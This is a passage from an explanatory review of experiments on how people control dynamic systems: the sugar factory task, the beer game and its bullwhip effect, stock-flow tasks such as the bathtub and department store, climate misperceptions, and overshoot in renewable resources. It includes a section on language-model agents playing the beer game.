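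Marescaux, Luc and Karnas tested the suggestion in 1989. They gave people a situation and asked how many workers they would hire to reach the target, which is the decision people make while playing, instead of asking them to predict the output. Participants did well when the situation came from their own game and the target was the one they had practised with, and badly when the experimenters made up the situation. In situations they had previously handled correctly, they repeated their earlier answer 57 per cent of the time.

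Dienes and Fahey confirmed this in 1995 and added a comparison. With the sugar factory and the non-salient person, people performed no better than chance in situations they had not met. With the salient person they also coped with new situations, so they had apparently learned a rule. This supports Broadbent's distinction between the two kinds of relationship, but explains the second mode as ordinary memory. The finding matters to anyone who supervises an automatic system, because a person who relies on a look-up table would not know what to do in a situation that is not in it.

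But people may use memories without being conscious of them. In a later experiment, reported in *The role of implicit memory in controlling a dynamic system*, Dienes and Fahey had 20 people run the factory for 80 turns, then showed them all twelve levels of output in random order. For each level, they asked what workforce the person would choose and, separately, whether the person remembered seeing that level during the game. People chose correctly for 26 per cent of the levels they had met and 7 per cent of those they had not. Whether they chose correctly did not depend on whether they recognised the level. The link between the two was significantly weaker than Dienes and Fahey calculated it would be if people were consciously recalling earlier turns.

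Dienes and Fahey concluded that people act on memories they do not know they have. Their test was fairly coarse, however, because it compared at most twelve answers per person. They could make the decisive calculation for only 14 of the 20 people. It was impossible, for example, for anyone who had seen every level during the game. It is also unclear what it means to remember an output of 6,000 tons after 80 turns in which that number came up repeatedly. They found the same independence in their data on the non-salient person, which makes a fluke less likely.

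Taatgen and Wallach accepted the look-up table but thought Dienes and Fahey had built it wrongly. Dienes and Fahey's computer model of a participant stored only successful turns and counted outputs of 8 and 10 as successes, though real participants did not know this. Taatgen and Wallach wrote a model that stores every turn and retrieves the one most similar to the current situation. The two models reproduced the data about equally well, so the argument for the second is that it needs fewer assumptions. Other researchers later built a general account of decision making, instance-based learning theory, on the same idea.

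Taatgen and Wallach also tested whether people have to act to learn. Twenty students ran the factory for 40 turns, and another twenty each stepped through a recording of one of those games. Then everyone ran the factory for 40 turns. The students who had only watched were on target 9.5 times and the others 10.2 times, a difference that could easily be chance. Berry had reported in 1991 that watching someone else run the factory did not help at all. Her participants watched the experimenter type, but Taatgen and Wallach's pressed a button to see each turn and so may have paid more attention.

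### What remains of the dissociation

Much of the evidence that people cannot explain what they do comes from asking them the wrong question or asking too early. In 1989 Stanley and three co-workers had participants stop after every ten turns and give complete instructions for doing the task, then asked new people to follow transcripts of these instructions. The instructions helped the newcomers only if the original participants had given them about 40 turns after their own control suddenly improved, so people could use what they knew well before they could pass it on. The same year, McGeorge and Burton turned participants' advice into computer programs where they could. Only about a third of the participants had described a method that worked at least as well as their own performance.

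In *Can Dynamic Control Task Knowledge be Communicated?*, Pierre-Jean Marescaux (1997) concluded that people can consciously access what they learn from the sugar factory, whether judged by verbal reports or by an objective test. Marescaux also concluded that there is little evidence for the strong dissociation earlier researchers had claimed.

Dienes and Berry agreed that, on an objective test, people can produce the knowledge they use to control the system when researchers ask for exactly that knowledge. But they proposed another standard, borrowed from research on subliminal perception, of whether people know that they have the knowledge. By this standard, someone who picks the right workforce but sincerely believes they are guessing has unconscious knowledge, even if a well-chosen question brings it out. Many participants did say that they were guessing or relying on intuition. As of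 1997, nobody had tested this properly for the control tasks by asking people how confident they were in each decision and comparing their confidence with their results, as researchers had done for artificial grammars.

Some findings are hard to explain if people use the same knowledge in the same way to control the factory and to explain it. In 1990 Squire and Frambach found that patients with amnesia learned to run the factory as well as other people in a first session but fell behind in a second. They suggested that by then the others had begun to form knowledge they could state. In 1992 Myers and Conner reported that people aged 30 to 59 controlled the factory as well as teenagers did but answered fewer questions about it correctly.

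The knowledge is also surprisingly hard to transfer to other tasks. In 1988 Berry and Broadbent used the same non-salient equation for four tasks, two with simulated persons and two with transport (a bus and a train). People who had practised with one person did better with the other, and the same was true of the bus and the train. But practice with a person did not help with transport, or vice versa. Telling people how two similar tasks were connected made transfer harder, though it should have helped.

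## The beer game: ordering while earlier orders are still on the way

In the beer game, players must keep placing orders while they wait simulated weeks for earlier ones to arrive, whereas the manager of the sugar factory saw the result of each decision on the next turn. MIT developed the board game in the 1960s to teach management students how economic systems behave over time. Thousands of people have played it, from school pupils to chief executives.

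### One change in demand

A team of four runs a supply chain. The retailer sells beer to customers and orders from the wholesaler, the wholesaler orders from the distributor, and the distributor orders from the factory, which can brew any amount. Each week, each player takes in any beer that has arrived, ships what their customer has ordered and decides how much to order. Players who run out owe the missing cases and ship them later. Every case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and every case owed costs a dollar. The team tries to keep its total cost as low as possible, but the players may not confer, and only the retailer sees what customers buy.

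An order takes a week or more to reach the supplier, and the beer then takes two weeks to arrive. Sterman gives the whole delay as three weeks in one place and at least four in another. If the supplier has run out, the player waits longer and cannot know how long.

The game begins in balance, with 12 cases in every player's stock and customers buying 4 a week. In week 5, customers start buying 8 a week, and they keep buying 8 until the end. This increase is the only outside change in the game.

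### What the players did

In *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, a 1987 working paper that became a journal article in 1989, Sterman analysed games he had collected over four years. The players were MIT students and business executives, and each bet a dollar that their team would have the lowest costs. They kept their records by hand, and Sterman discarded games with too many errors, which left 11 of 48 games and 44 players. The discarded games tended to have slightly larger swings and higher costs, so the remaining teams were probably a little better than most.

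These teams spent an average of $2,028, about ten times a benchmark of $204. To find the benchmark, Sterman had a computer play all four roles with a simple ordering rule and searched for the settings that cost least. The simulated players had no more information each week than the real ones, but the settings found this way suited this particular game. Under the rule, those settings bring every stock to exactly zero once customers buy 8 cases a week. Real players could not have aimed for that without knowing what customers would do.

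A cruder rule, which makes no attempt to manage stock, gives a fairer comparison. If all four players simply pass on each order they receive, then with a four-week delay the distributor ends up permanently owing 4 cases, the wholesaler 8 and the retailer 12, and the team spends roughly $800 in 36 weeks. Sterman's teams spent about two and a half times as much.

They spent it on swings. As the extra demand drained the retailer's stock, and then the other stocks up the chain, players ordered more and more. The largest backlog averaged 35 cases and usually came between weeks 20 and 25. Then the beer arrived, stocks rose to an average peak of 40 cases, and orders collapsed. The swings also grew from one stage to the next:

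| | Highest weekly order (cases) | Variance of orders | Cost | Benchmark cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 8 | 1.6 | – | – |
| Retailer | 15 | 13 | $383 | $46 |
| Wholesaler | 19 | 23 | $635 | $50 |
| Distributor | 27 | 45 | $630 | $54 |
| Factory | 32 | 72 | $380 | $54 |

Customers increased their purchases by 4 cases a week, and the factory increased its production by 28. Researchers call this the bullwhip effect, in which swings in orders get larger further up the supply chain.

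After the game, Sterman asked players to sketch what they thought customers had bought each week. Most drew a wave that peaked at 12 to 40 cases and then fell to between 0 and 12. Many were shocked to see the real figures, and some refused to believe them. Few suggested that their own decisions had caused the swings. When he asked how they could do better, many said they needed better forecasts of customer demand.

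This guess was understandable for the players higher up the chain, because a factory manager sees only the distributor's orders, and those did rise and fall. But better forecasts, the players' remedy, would not have helped much, because a manager who forgets what is already on order will order too much even with a perfect forecast.

### The ordering rule

Sterman thought players began with the number of cases they expected to sell and adjusted it up or down. He wrote this as a rule:

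O = max(0, expected demand + α(S′ − S − β·SL))

- **O** is the number of cases the player orders this week, which cannot be less than zero.
- **Expected demand** is the player's forecast of the next order from their customer, a weighted average of the latest order and the previous forecast.
- **S** is the player's stock minus any cases they owe.
- **SL** is the supply line, meaning all the cases they have ordered and not yet received.
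- **S′** is the target, which combines the stock the player wants with the supply line they want.
- **α** is the fraction of the gap that the player tries to close each week.
- **β** is the fraction of the supply line that the player takes into account. At 1 they count every case on order, and at 0 they forget an order until it arrives.

Suppose a player's stock is 8 cases below target, deliveries take four weeks, and the player orders the whole gap at once, so α is 1. If the player counts orders already under way, they order 8 extra cases in the first week and none after that, because those 8 will close the gap. If the player ignores orders under way, they are still 8 cases short in the second, third and fourth weeks and order another 8 each time, for a total of 32 extra cases, 24 more than they need. Sterman compares this player to a hungry diner who orders another dinner every time the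 waiter passes, until the first one arrives.

Sterman estimated the values for each of the 44 players from their orders. On average, α was 0.26 and β was 0.34, while the cheapest settings in his search had both at 1. Only five players took account of more than two-thirds of their supply line. The rule explained an average of 71 per cent of the variance in a player's orders. But when Sterman simulated the games using each player's own values, the simulated costs explained only 40 per cent of the variation in the real ones.

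The average player's error looks small in isolation. With α at 0.26 and β at 0.34, the player in the example would order about 2 extra cases in the first week and a little over 9 altogether, because someone who closes the gap slowly has time to see deliveries arrive. Four such players in a chain do much worse, because when they all order more, suppliers run out, deliveries take longer, and players with empty shelves keep ordering.

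Some players were far from average. On a team called Grizzly, the factory manager ignored the supply line entirely and ordered 65 per cent of the gap every week. The distributor's orders rose from 4 to 20 cases, the manager's rose from 4 to 50, and the factory later had 69 cases in stock. On a team called Suds, the factory manager counted the whole supply line and ordered 35 per cent of the gap each week. The distributor's orders reached 50 cases, but the manager increased production by less than those orders had risen.

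Sterman calls errors like these misperceptions of feedback. People neglect the pending effects of actions they have already taken, underestimate how long those effects take to appear, and do not see that their own decisions change the conditions they will face later.

It is harder to tell whether managers make the same mistake at work. Sterman compared the game with American industrial production from 1947 to 1987 and found that output of materials swung more widely around its trend than output of consumer goods (a standard deviation of 10 per cent against 6.2). But firms also order in large batches, stock up when prices are low and inflate their orders when suppliers ration goods, which can all produce a bullwhip effect. The game shows that the effect can arise without these causes, because its prices are fixed, players order every week and each supplier has only one customer. Sterman suspected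 that the problem occurs in industries such as commercial construction, where each firm knows what it has started to build but not what its competitors have. He did not believe that real managers forget their own orders.

### An industry that is its own customer

*Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making* (Sterman, 1989) describes another experiment, in which people played alone, could see every variable and had as much time as they wanted. Forty-nine students, economists and executives each managed an entire machine-making industry. In each two-year period, they decided how many machines the industry should order for its own use. Makers of consumer goods ordered 450 machines a period at first and 500 from the third period on. A tenth of the industry's own machines wore out every period, so with 500 machines it had to order 50 to stay the same size.

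The task is difficult because the industry buys machines from itself. When managers order more machines to catch up with demand, they add to the orders waiting to be filled, and the shortage gets worse before it gets better. Sterman scored participants by the average gap between the production they needed and their capacity. The best possible score was 19. The participants averaged 591, or 432 excluding one who scored over 8,000. The lowest score was 78. Only four participants had brought the industry back into balance by the end of the 36 periods.

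One typical participant responded to the rise in orders by tripling the industry's capacity, stopped ordering when demand suddenly vanished, and then had to wait 24 years for the surplus machines to wear out. Another made a smaller mistake after cutting capacity almost to the right level. The industry had 570 machines, customers wanted 500, and 60 machines were about to wear out, so the participant ordered 60 replacements. That order raised total demand to 560 just as capacity fell to 510, leaving the industry short of machines again.

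Sterman fitted a similar ordering rule to these decisions. For 27 of the 49 participants, he found no reliable sign that they took the supply line into account. When he simulated the average participant in the full system, the industry went through booms and slumps much like those the real participants produced. When he cut the loop through which the industry's own orders added to demand, the same rule brought the industry smoothly to its new size. The rule was reasonable for a small firm whose orders don't affect the market, but participants were using it in a system where their orders strongly affected demand.

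### Boom and bust

Sterman had not varied the strength of the feedback in either task, so participants might have done badly for reasons other than the feedback. Mark Paich of Colorado College and Sterman addressed this in *Boom, bust, and failures to learn in experimental markets* (1992). They had 122 MIT students manage a firm selling a new product in a simulated market, setting its price and production capacity for 40 quarters against a simulated rival.

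Recent buyers recommend the product to others, so sales grow faster and faster. Once most people who want it have bought it, sales drop to replacements for worn-out units. New capacity takes a year on average to come into use, so a firm that expands to meet the peak is still adding capacity as sales fall. Paich and Sterman created five versions of the market that differed in the strength of word of mouth and how long the product lasted. Each student was to play all five, in varying order.

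Paich and Sterman compared each student's profit with that of a simple rule that projected the latest growth rate forward and priced the product at cost plus 25 per cent. The rule ignored market saturation, yet it made more profit than the student in 492 of the 565 games. Paich and Sterman had expected students to beat it easily. In the market with the weakest feedback, the students made an average profit of $605 million and the rule made $922 million. In the market with the strongest feedback, the students lost an average of $121 million and the rule made $229 million.

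Students built too little capacity during the boom and cut it too slowly during the slump. They also charged too little while they had more orders than they could fill, which brought in still more customers and hastened the slump. These results are consistent with people ignoring feedback. However, a market with strong word of mouth also changes faster, which penalises anyone who reacts slowly, whatever the reason. Paich and Sterman's comparison with the rule only partly corrects for this.

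The students improved with practice, from 13 per cent of the rule's profit in their first game to 63 per cent in their fifth, although the fifth was no better than the fourth. They did not improve more in the markets with strong feedback than in the others. Paich and Sterman estimated how the students made their decisions and found that they relied increasingly on the sales they remembered from earlier games and less on current sales. They had apparently learned roughly how large the market would become but very little about why it grew and shrank.

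### Twenty games in a row

Martin, Gonzalez and Lebiere, in *Learning to Make Decisions in Dynamic Environments*, argued that people do badly at the beer game simply because they play it only once. They paid 13 Carnegie Mellon University students to play 20 games of 52 weeks each, so each student made 1,040 decisions. Students could earn a bonus for meeting cost targets that became stricter over time. Each student played the distributor, while the computer played the other roles and passed on the orders it received.

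Martin and colleagues analysed the results of 11 students. In the first game, stocks swung up and down as they had in earlier experiments. Costs fell until about the ninth game, and by the twentieth the students had mostly stopped the swings. So people can learn to control the system, which contradicts the strongest reading of Sterman's argument. Sterman did expect people to learn when results come quickly. He gave the example of drinking alcohol, where most people learn after a few hangovers that the last drink has not yet taken effect.

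It is less clear what the students learned. Customers began buying 8 cases a week at the same point in every game, and by the ninth game the students were building up stock beforehand, which helps only if the player knows when demand will change. The computer players also made the game much easier, because they did not place panic orders. Martin and colleagues acknowledged that they had simplified the game and did not yet know how well the skill would transfer to other conditions. Giving practised players a different pattern of demand would show whether they had learned to account for their supply line or had only memorised the original pattern.

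They lean towards memory as the explanation for the students' results. They wrote a computer program that works much like the look-up table from the sugar factory research. Although the program had no understanding of delays, its average costs over 20 games followed nearly the same curve as the students'.

### Language models as players

In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) replaced each of the four players with a separate AI agent run by a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. They compared the results with those of more than 100 students from 12 classes at Georgia Tech. Older models, such as GPT-4o mini, ran up roughly twice the student teams' costs in the game. Newer models that reason step by step did better than the students. Costs were 33 per cent lower with GPT-5 mini and 77 per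 cent lower with Qwen-3 4B, a small model that anyone can download.

Long and colleagues' best result, a saving of 80 per cent, came from Qwen-3 4B with an improved prompt, a cap on spending and a central program that shared information with the agents. Ordinary players do not have this help, so the 77 per cent is the fairer comparison. It is still approximate, because the costs and savings reported for the two models imply different average costs for the students, about 5,900 and 6,900.

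The agents were also unreliable. Long and colleagues ran the same 25-week game 30 times with each model, keeping the demand and instructions identical:

| Model | Average cost | Highest cost | Standard deviation as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 4B | 1,585 | 2,847 | 26% |
| GPT-5 mini | 3,927 | 8,644 | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick 17B | 4,026 | 8,912 | 52% |
| Qwen-3 4B after training on the game | 952 | 1,353 | 13% |

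Long and colleagues elsewhere give a figure of 46 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick. The retailer's orders varied little from run to run, but the differences grew towards the factory and over the weeks, even when customers bought 4 cases every week. Asking the model for 10 or 100 answers and taking the most common one did not help. Long and colleagues concluded that the models lack a sound ordering policy, and named overreacting to backlogs and neglecting orders already on the way as typical errors.

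Training one shared Qwen-3 4B model on simulated games, using the costs of all four stages, lowered its costs and made its play steadier. Training a separate model for each stage on that stage's own costs gave worse results than no training. A cap on spending reduced the untrained model's average cost by 22 per cent and its highest cost by 45 per cent. But Long and colleagues set the cap at twice total customer demand, which players don't know in advance, and they acknowledge that choosing a cap is difficult when demand is uncertain.

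The comparison with people has limits too. Long and colleagues describe performance exceeding that of "human experts", but their baseline is students, though they cite earlier studies in which students and managers performed similarly. The main tests also used the standard jump in demand from 4 cases to 8. Descriptions of the game have repeated this pattern for decades, so it may have been in the models' training data.

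Jiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity*, avoided that problem by drawing customer demand at random each week, between 0 and 8 cases. They used two models from DeepSeek and two from OpenAI, with one in each pair better at reasoning, and ran each team 32 times for 20 weeks. Every team produced a bullwhip effect, and the variance of orders increased by 74 to 82 per cent along the chain. Jiang and colleagues fitted an equation adapted from Sterman's to the orders and found that the agents consistently gave too little weight to orders still on the way. A simple rule that tracked recent demand produced no significant bullwhip effect.

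The researchers describe the models as far steadier than people, based on averages that a few extreme players distort. Without shared information, the variance of orders averaged 39 for DeepSeek's weaker model and 8,434 for one group of human players, but the medians were 19 and 20. The typical human player in this comparison was about as steady as the typical agent, and the high human average came from a few people who placed enormous orders.

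Jiang and colleagues found that orders varied less when every agent could see the others' stocks and backlogs. Long and colleagues found that sharing information about stocks and outstanding orders did little to help their agents and often made the swings worse, but telling them what customers were buying helped. The two groups used different models, prompts and patterns of demand, and either result could depend on those choices.

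Putting a better reasoning model in just one of the three upstream roles lowered that agent's own costs but raised the total cost of the chain. The agents' apparent selfishness may come partly from their assigned goal, because Jiang and colleagues had each agent minimise its own costs, whereas Sterman's teams were trying to minimise a shared total.

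## The bathtub and the department store: judging a stock from its flows

Players in the beer game have to deal with delays, feedback and three other people at once, so it is hard to tell which of these makes them do badly. The usual explanation was that people understand each part and lose track only when the parts interact. Linda Booth Sweeney, of Harvard's school of education, and John Sterman tested this with short paper tasks. The tasks isolate one skill needed in microworlds, working out how a stock changes from the rates at which it fills and drains. Participants control nothing and can see all the figures, and most of the tasks have no delays or feedback.

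Suppose there are 20 people in a shop. Over the next four minutes, 10, 8, 6 and 4 people enter, and 5 leave each minute. The number inside goes to 25, 28, 29 and then 28. The shop is fullest after the third minute, although the most people entered in the first. Working this out only requires knowing that a stock rises as long as more flows in than out.

### The bathtub

In *Bathtub Dynamics*, Booth Sweeney and Sterman (2000) gave students at MIT's management school a picture of a bathtub and a graph of the water running in and out. Essentially all of the students had taken calculus. The tub held 100 litres at the start and drained at a steady 50 litres a minute. The inflow was 75 litres a minute for four minutes and 25 for the next four, then repeated. The students had to draw the amount of water in the tub over 16 minutes. The correct graph rises in a straight line to 200 litres, falls in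 a straight line to 100, then repeats. Some students got the same figures as payments into and out of a company's bank account.

Booth Sweeney and Sterman checked each drawing against seven criteria, and the 182 students met an average of 77 per cent of them. Only 63 per cent drew the correct amounts, so no more than that got the whole task right. A fifth did not draw the stock rising when more was coming in than going out. Students did better with the bathtub than with the bank account (83 against 69 per cent), perhaps because some of them imagined money moving once a week instead of continuously.

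The following semester, 150 other students got a graph in which the inflow fell steadily from 100 litres a minute to zero and then climbed back. They met only 48 per cent of the criteria. Fewer than half drew the stock rising whenever the inflow exceeded the outflow. One student, who had a doctorate in physics, wrote down the correct equations and then drew a curve unrelated to them.

Many students copied the shape of the flow when they drew the stock. When the inflow jumped from one level to another, 11 per cent drew the stock jumping too, which would mean 100 litres appearing in the tub instantly. When the inflow changed gradually, only two of the 150 drew a jump, but 72 drew a stock with sharp corners like those of the inflow.

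A third task added a delay. A factory holds 50,000 units in stock and makes and sells 10,000 a week. Orders suddenly rise to 11,000, but production cannot change for four weeks, so the factory loses 4,000 units of stock. To replace them it has to make more than 11,000 a week for a while. Only 44 per cent of 225 students drew production rising above orders. In 89 per cent of the drawings the extra production was either missing or did not match the lost stock. Students who had played the beer game scored higher, but mainly because they drew production swinging up and down. One wrote in the margin, "Some sort of wild variation (this is the beer game, right?)." They were no better at making the quantities add up.

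### The department store

In the department-store task, participants read a graph instead of drawing one. One jagged line shows the number of people entering a store in each of 30 minutes, and another shows the number leaving. Participants are asked when the most people entered, when the most people left, when the most people were in the store and when the fewest were. They can also tick a box to say that the answer cannot be determined.

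The lines cross once, at minute 13. Until then more people enter than leave, and afterwards more leave than enter, so the store is fullest at that point. It is emptiest at minute 30, because the area between the lines after the crossing is twice the area before it. When the researchers asked twelve members of MIT's support staff which area was larger, all of them answered correctly.

Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2008), in *Why don’t well-educated adults understand accumulation*, gave this task to 173 graduate students, most of them at MIT, at the start of a course on systems thinking. Nearly all could read the graph, with 96 per cent finding the minute when the most people entered and 95 per cent the minute when the most left. But only 44 per cent knew when the store was fullest and 31 per cent when it was emptiest. They call this difficulty stock-flow failure. In *Does Formal System Dynamics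 Training Improve People’s Understanding of Accumulation*, Sterman examined whether a course corrects it, using other MIT students.

The most common wrong answer for when the store was fullest was minute 8, which 29 per cent chose. The store was filling fastest then, because the number of people entering exceeded the number leaving by the widest margin. Cronin and colleagues attribute such answers to the correlation heuristic, the belief that a stock moves in the same way as its inflow, or as the difference between its inflow and outflow. In the shop example, a person who uses this heuristic will say that the shop was fullest in the first minute.

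The heuristic sometimes works. If the net flow into a stock grows exponentially, the stock grows exponentially too. Cronin and colleagues point out that the American budget deficit and the national debt were highly correlated from 1950 to 2005. But any deficit adds to the debt, which falls only when the government runs a surplus. The correlation makes it natural to think, wrongly, that a smaller deficit means a smaller debt.

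Researchers in other countries have repeated the bathtub tasks, and Cronin and colleagues report that their students also copied the shape of the flows. Kapmeier (2004), in *Findings From Four Years of Bathtub Dynamics at Higher Management Education Institutions*, describes a long series of these tests in Stuttgart.

### Simpler displays, incentives and feedback

Thirty minutes of data may be too much to keep in mind, or line graphs may confuse people. To test these explanations, Cronin and colleagues cut the data to 12 minutes and gave each of 271 MIT students one of four versions. The first row of the table shows the original group for comparison.

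| Display | Knew when the store was fullest | Knew when it was emptiest |
|---|---|---|
| Line graph, 30 minutes | 44% | 31% |
| Line graph, 12 minutes | 52% | 41% |
| Bar graph, 12 minutes | 69% | 55% |
| Table of numbers, 12 minutes | 54% | 45% |
| Written sentences, 12 minutes | 47% | 42% |

Cronin and colleagues concluded that the display does not explain the failure, because none of the differences they tested was statistically significant. That conclusion is slightly too strong. Only 59 to 78 students saw each version, and the advantage of bars over lines on the first question narrowly missed significance. Students given 12 bars also did far better than those given the original graph, although the two groups took the test in different years. Still, almost a third of the students with the easiest version did not know when the store was fullest.

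The display did change which mistakes people made. Among students who got the first question wrong, 44 per cent of those with the line graph chose the minute when the store was filling fastest, compared with 3 per cent of those with the table. About half of the students who answered wrongly in the table and text versions said the answer could not be determined. Some of them may have thought they needed to know how many people were in the store at the start, but that number does not affect when the store is fullest.

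Cronin and colleagues then tested whether people did badly because they weren't trying. They told 32 undergraduates at George Mason University that they could leave as soon as all four answers were right, or after an hour. A control group of 37 only had to hand in their answers. On the first attempt, 16 per cent of the students with the incentive knew when the store was fullest, compared with 19 per cent of the control group. The incentive may have been weaker than it seems, because students who want to leave early have a reason to hurry as well as to think.

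The experimenter marked wrong answers and sent the students back to try again. Many did not believe their answers were wrong. After the second attempt, 28 per cent had found when the store was fullest, and after the seventh 81 per cent had, but the rest never did. Cronin and colleagues stress how slow this was and say the rate of success did not increase, but they compared only the first two attempts. On the third, nine of the 23 students who were still wrong got it right. These students may not have understood anything, since someone who knows only that an answer is wrong can guess the crossing point next.

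A smaller experiment gives the plainest evidence that some people lack the concept. Thirty-seven George Mason students read that a store starts empty, that 10 people enter every minute and that 5 leave, and were asked how many people were inside after each of the first five minutes. The answer is 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, but 18 of the 37 got it wrong, and most of those wrote 5 every time. The students then saw a simple graph and had to say when the store was fullest. All 18 failed, while about half of the 19 who had done the sum correctly got it right.

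### How often people copy the flow

In their last experiment, Cronin and colleagues had 282 MIT students draw the number of people in the store instead of picking a minute. Each student saw one of eight pairs of flows, without numbers, and the starting point of the curve. Overall, 54 per cent drew the right shape. The share ranged from 83 per cent when both flows were constant to 19 per cent when the inflow followed an S-shaped curve. Of the wrong drawings, 71 per cent had the same shape as the inflow or the net flow.

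That last figure combines serious mistakes with slight ones. In one version the inflow starts level with the outflow and rises in a straight line, so the store fills faster and faster. Most of the students who got this wrong drew a straight rising line, so they knew that the store was filling but not that it was filling at an increasing rate. The mistake is more serious when the heuristic gives the wrong direction. In another version the number of people entering falls but never drops below the number leaving, so the store keeps filling. About 15 per cent of the students who saw it drew the store emptying. In the reverse case, where entries rise but stay below departures, about 18 per cent drew the store filling. So only a minority of the MIT students applied the heuristic in its crudest form.

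### Carbon dioxide in the atmosphere

Carbon dioxide in the atmosphere is a stock. Emissions add to it, and natural processes such as plant growth remove some of it. Cronin and colleagues put greenhouse gas emissions at roughly double the rate of removal. Suppose people emit 10 units a year and nature removes 5, so the atmosphere gains 5. If people cut emissions by 30 per cent and removal stays the same, the atmosphere still gains 2 units a year. The concentration stops rising only when emissions fall to the rate of removal.

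Sterman and Booth Sweeney report in *Public Understanding of Global Warming* that participants often chose paths for emissions and concentrations that together violated the conservation of matter. Many believed that temperatures respond immediately, peaking when emissions peak. Even more thought that holding emissions near their current level, as the Kyoto Protocol of 1997 called for, would stabilise the climate.

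*Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change* (Sterman and Booth Sweeney, 2007) reported the same error among 212 graduate students. Most expected the concentration of greenhouse gases in the atmosphere to follow the same pattern as emissions, so they believed it could level off while emissions stayed above removal. This is like believing that a bathtub filling faster than it drains will never overflow.

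Sterman thinks the error helps explain public opinion. He told MIT News that the public fears many risks, such as plane crashes, far more than the evidence warrants, but is complacent about the climate. A person who believes that the concentration falls as soon as emissions do will see little harm in waiting to cut them. But people may also want to wait because cuts are expensive or because they distrust the forecasts, and a drawing task cannot separate these motives. The climate tasks also test more than an understanding of accumulation, since a participant may understand bathtubs but have wrong ideas about how nature removes carbon dioxide.

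### How much of the error comes from the task

Critics suspect that the tasks measure something other than an understanding of stocks and flows, such as skill with graphs. Jensen (2005), in *Balancing Bathtubs in Math Class*, notes that the bathtub tasks require people to graph a container's contents as well as work them out. She adds that the diagrams used to teach system dynamics give no indication of how a flow's behaviour affects a stock. The department-store results partly answer the objection about graphs, because people who could read the graph, or who had no graph, still made mistakes.

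The story around the numbers matters more. Cronin and colleagues found no significant difference when they replaced the store with a bathtub or with two cars driving one behind the other, but they had only 47 participants across all three stories. In *Effects of domain experience in the stock–flow failure*, Brunstein, Gonzalez and Kanter (2010) gave 180 medical students and 180 undergraduates the original graph with one of six stories, about 30 from each group per story. The table gives the share who knew when the stock was highest.

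| Stock | What fills and drains it | Medical students | Undergraduates |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in a store | People entering and leaving | 69% | 27% |
| Body weight | Energy consumed and spent | 47% | 30% |
| Body fluids | Intravenous fluid and urine | 33% | 3% |
| Bone tissue | Cells that build and break down bone | 14% | 13% |
| Body temperature | Attempts to stay warm and to cool down | 7% | 3% |
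| Blood glucose | Production of glucagon and insulin | 6% | 0% |

Brunstein and colleagues expected medical training to help with the medical stories, but mostly it did not. The medical students did clearly better than the undergraduates on the store, body weight and fluids, but no better on bone, temperature and glucose. Their scores did not depend on how long they had studied medicine, though they had studied it for only a year and a half on average. The medical students also took the test online and the undergraduates took it on paper, so the difference between the groups may have several causes.

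However, the graph and the method were the same within each group, and the scores still ranged from almost none to more than two-thirds. A fixed inability to understand accumulation would not produce such a range. Some of the stories were also poor examples of a stock. Glucagon and insulin are hormones that make the body release or take up glucose, not flows of glucose, so a medical student who knows this has good reason to be puzzled by the question. This can't explain the whole failure, because 73 per cent of the undergraduates were also wrong about the store.

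Psychologists who study decisions in natural settings raise a broader objection. People fill bathtubs and manage bank accounts without trouble, so perhaps they understand stocks and flows and fail only on unfamiliar paper tests. But a bather can watch the water and turn off the tap without inferring the level from two flow rates. Beer game players can likewise count the cases they have in stock. Someone could therefore fail the department-store task and still control a visible stock well. Giving the same people a paper task and a microworld with the same stock would help settle this.

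Booth Sweeney and Sterman reply that managers and officials often have only graphs and spreadsheets to go by, so the paper task is the natural setting. Their example is the number of Americans who have ever used cocaine. This stock grows when people try the drug for the first time and shrinks only when users die. Government surveys recorded a sharp drop from the late 1980s, which the George H. W. Bush administration took as a sign that its war on drugs was working. In 1993 the modeller Jack Homer worked out that the number could not have fallen so fast even if nobody new had tried cocaine. He estimated that more than 60 million people would have used it by 1995, whereas the government's figure was about 25 million. According to Booth Sweeney and Sterman, nobody in the drug policy establishment had pointed out the inconsistency before him. They take this as stock-flow failure among experts,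 though officials who liked the figures also had little reason to check them.

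## Fisheries and reindeer pastures: overshoot with a single owner

A fish population is a stock that nobody can see, so managers have to judge it from catches and surveys. When a fishery declines, though, people usually blame the tragedy of the commons rather than poor judgement. The idea goes back to a 1954 article by the economist Scott Gordon and takes its name from a 1968 article by the biologist Garrett Hardin. Suppose ten boats share a fishery, and every extra tonne caught this year reduces their combined later catches by two tonnes. An owner who takes an extra tonne gains one tonne and loses only 0.2. If all ten do this, each gains one tonne and loses two. Someone who owned the whole fishery would not take the extra tonne, because the full two-tonne loss would be theirs.

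If shared access were the whole problem, ownership should solve it. The 1982 law of the sea gave coastal states exclusive control of more than 90 per cent of fish resources (Hey, Neugebauer and Sadrieh, 2009, *An Experimental Analysis of Optimal Renewable Resource Management*). The United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization had expected much from this change, but in 1992 it found fisheries generally worse off than ten years before (Moxnes, *The Tragedy of Overshoots*). The commons explanation could still hold, because fishermen within one country still compete and governments subsidised their fleets. Erling Moxnes, of the University of Bergen, therefore ran laboratory experiments in which each participant had a resource of their own.

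### How a fish stock grows

Biologists often describe the growth of a fish stock with the logistic equation:

yearly growth = r × stock × (1 − stock / K)

Here *r* is the growth rate and *K* is the capacity, the largest stock the sea can support. If *r* is 0.4 and *K* is 1,000 tonnes, a stock of 500 tonnes grows by 100 tonnes a year. No other stock size grows by more, so 100 tonnes is the largest catch an owner can take every year. A stock of 300 tonnes grows by only 84 tonnes because there are fewer fish to breed, and a stock of 700 tonnes also grows by 84 because the fish compete for food.

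Suppose years of overfishing have reduced the stock to 300 tonnes, and the owner cuts the catch from 100 to 90. The stock grows by 84 and loses 90, so it shrinks to 294. The next year it grows by only 83 and shrinks to 287. The losses start small but grow. The owner can catch 90 tonnes a year for 13 years, but in the fourteenth only 8 tonnes are left. This is overshoot: going past a sustainable level because corrections come too late or are too weak.

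If an owner instead stops fishing for two years, the stock will recover to 479 tonnes. The owner can then catch 78 tonnes in the third year and 100 in every year after that. By the end of the fourteenth year, each owner will have caught about 1,178 tonnes, but the second will still have 500 tonnes in the sea.

### One owner, too many boats

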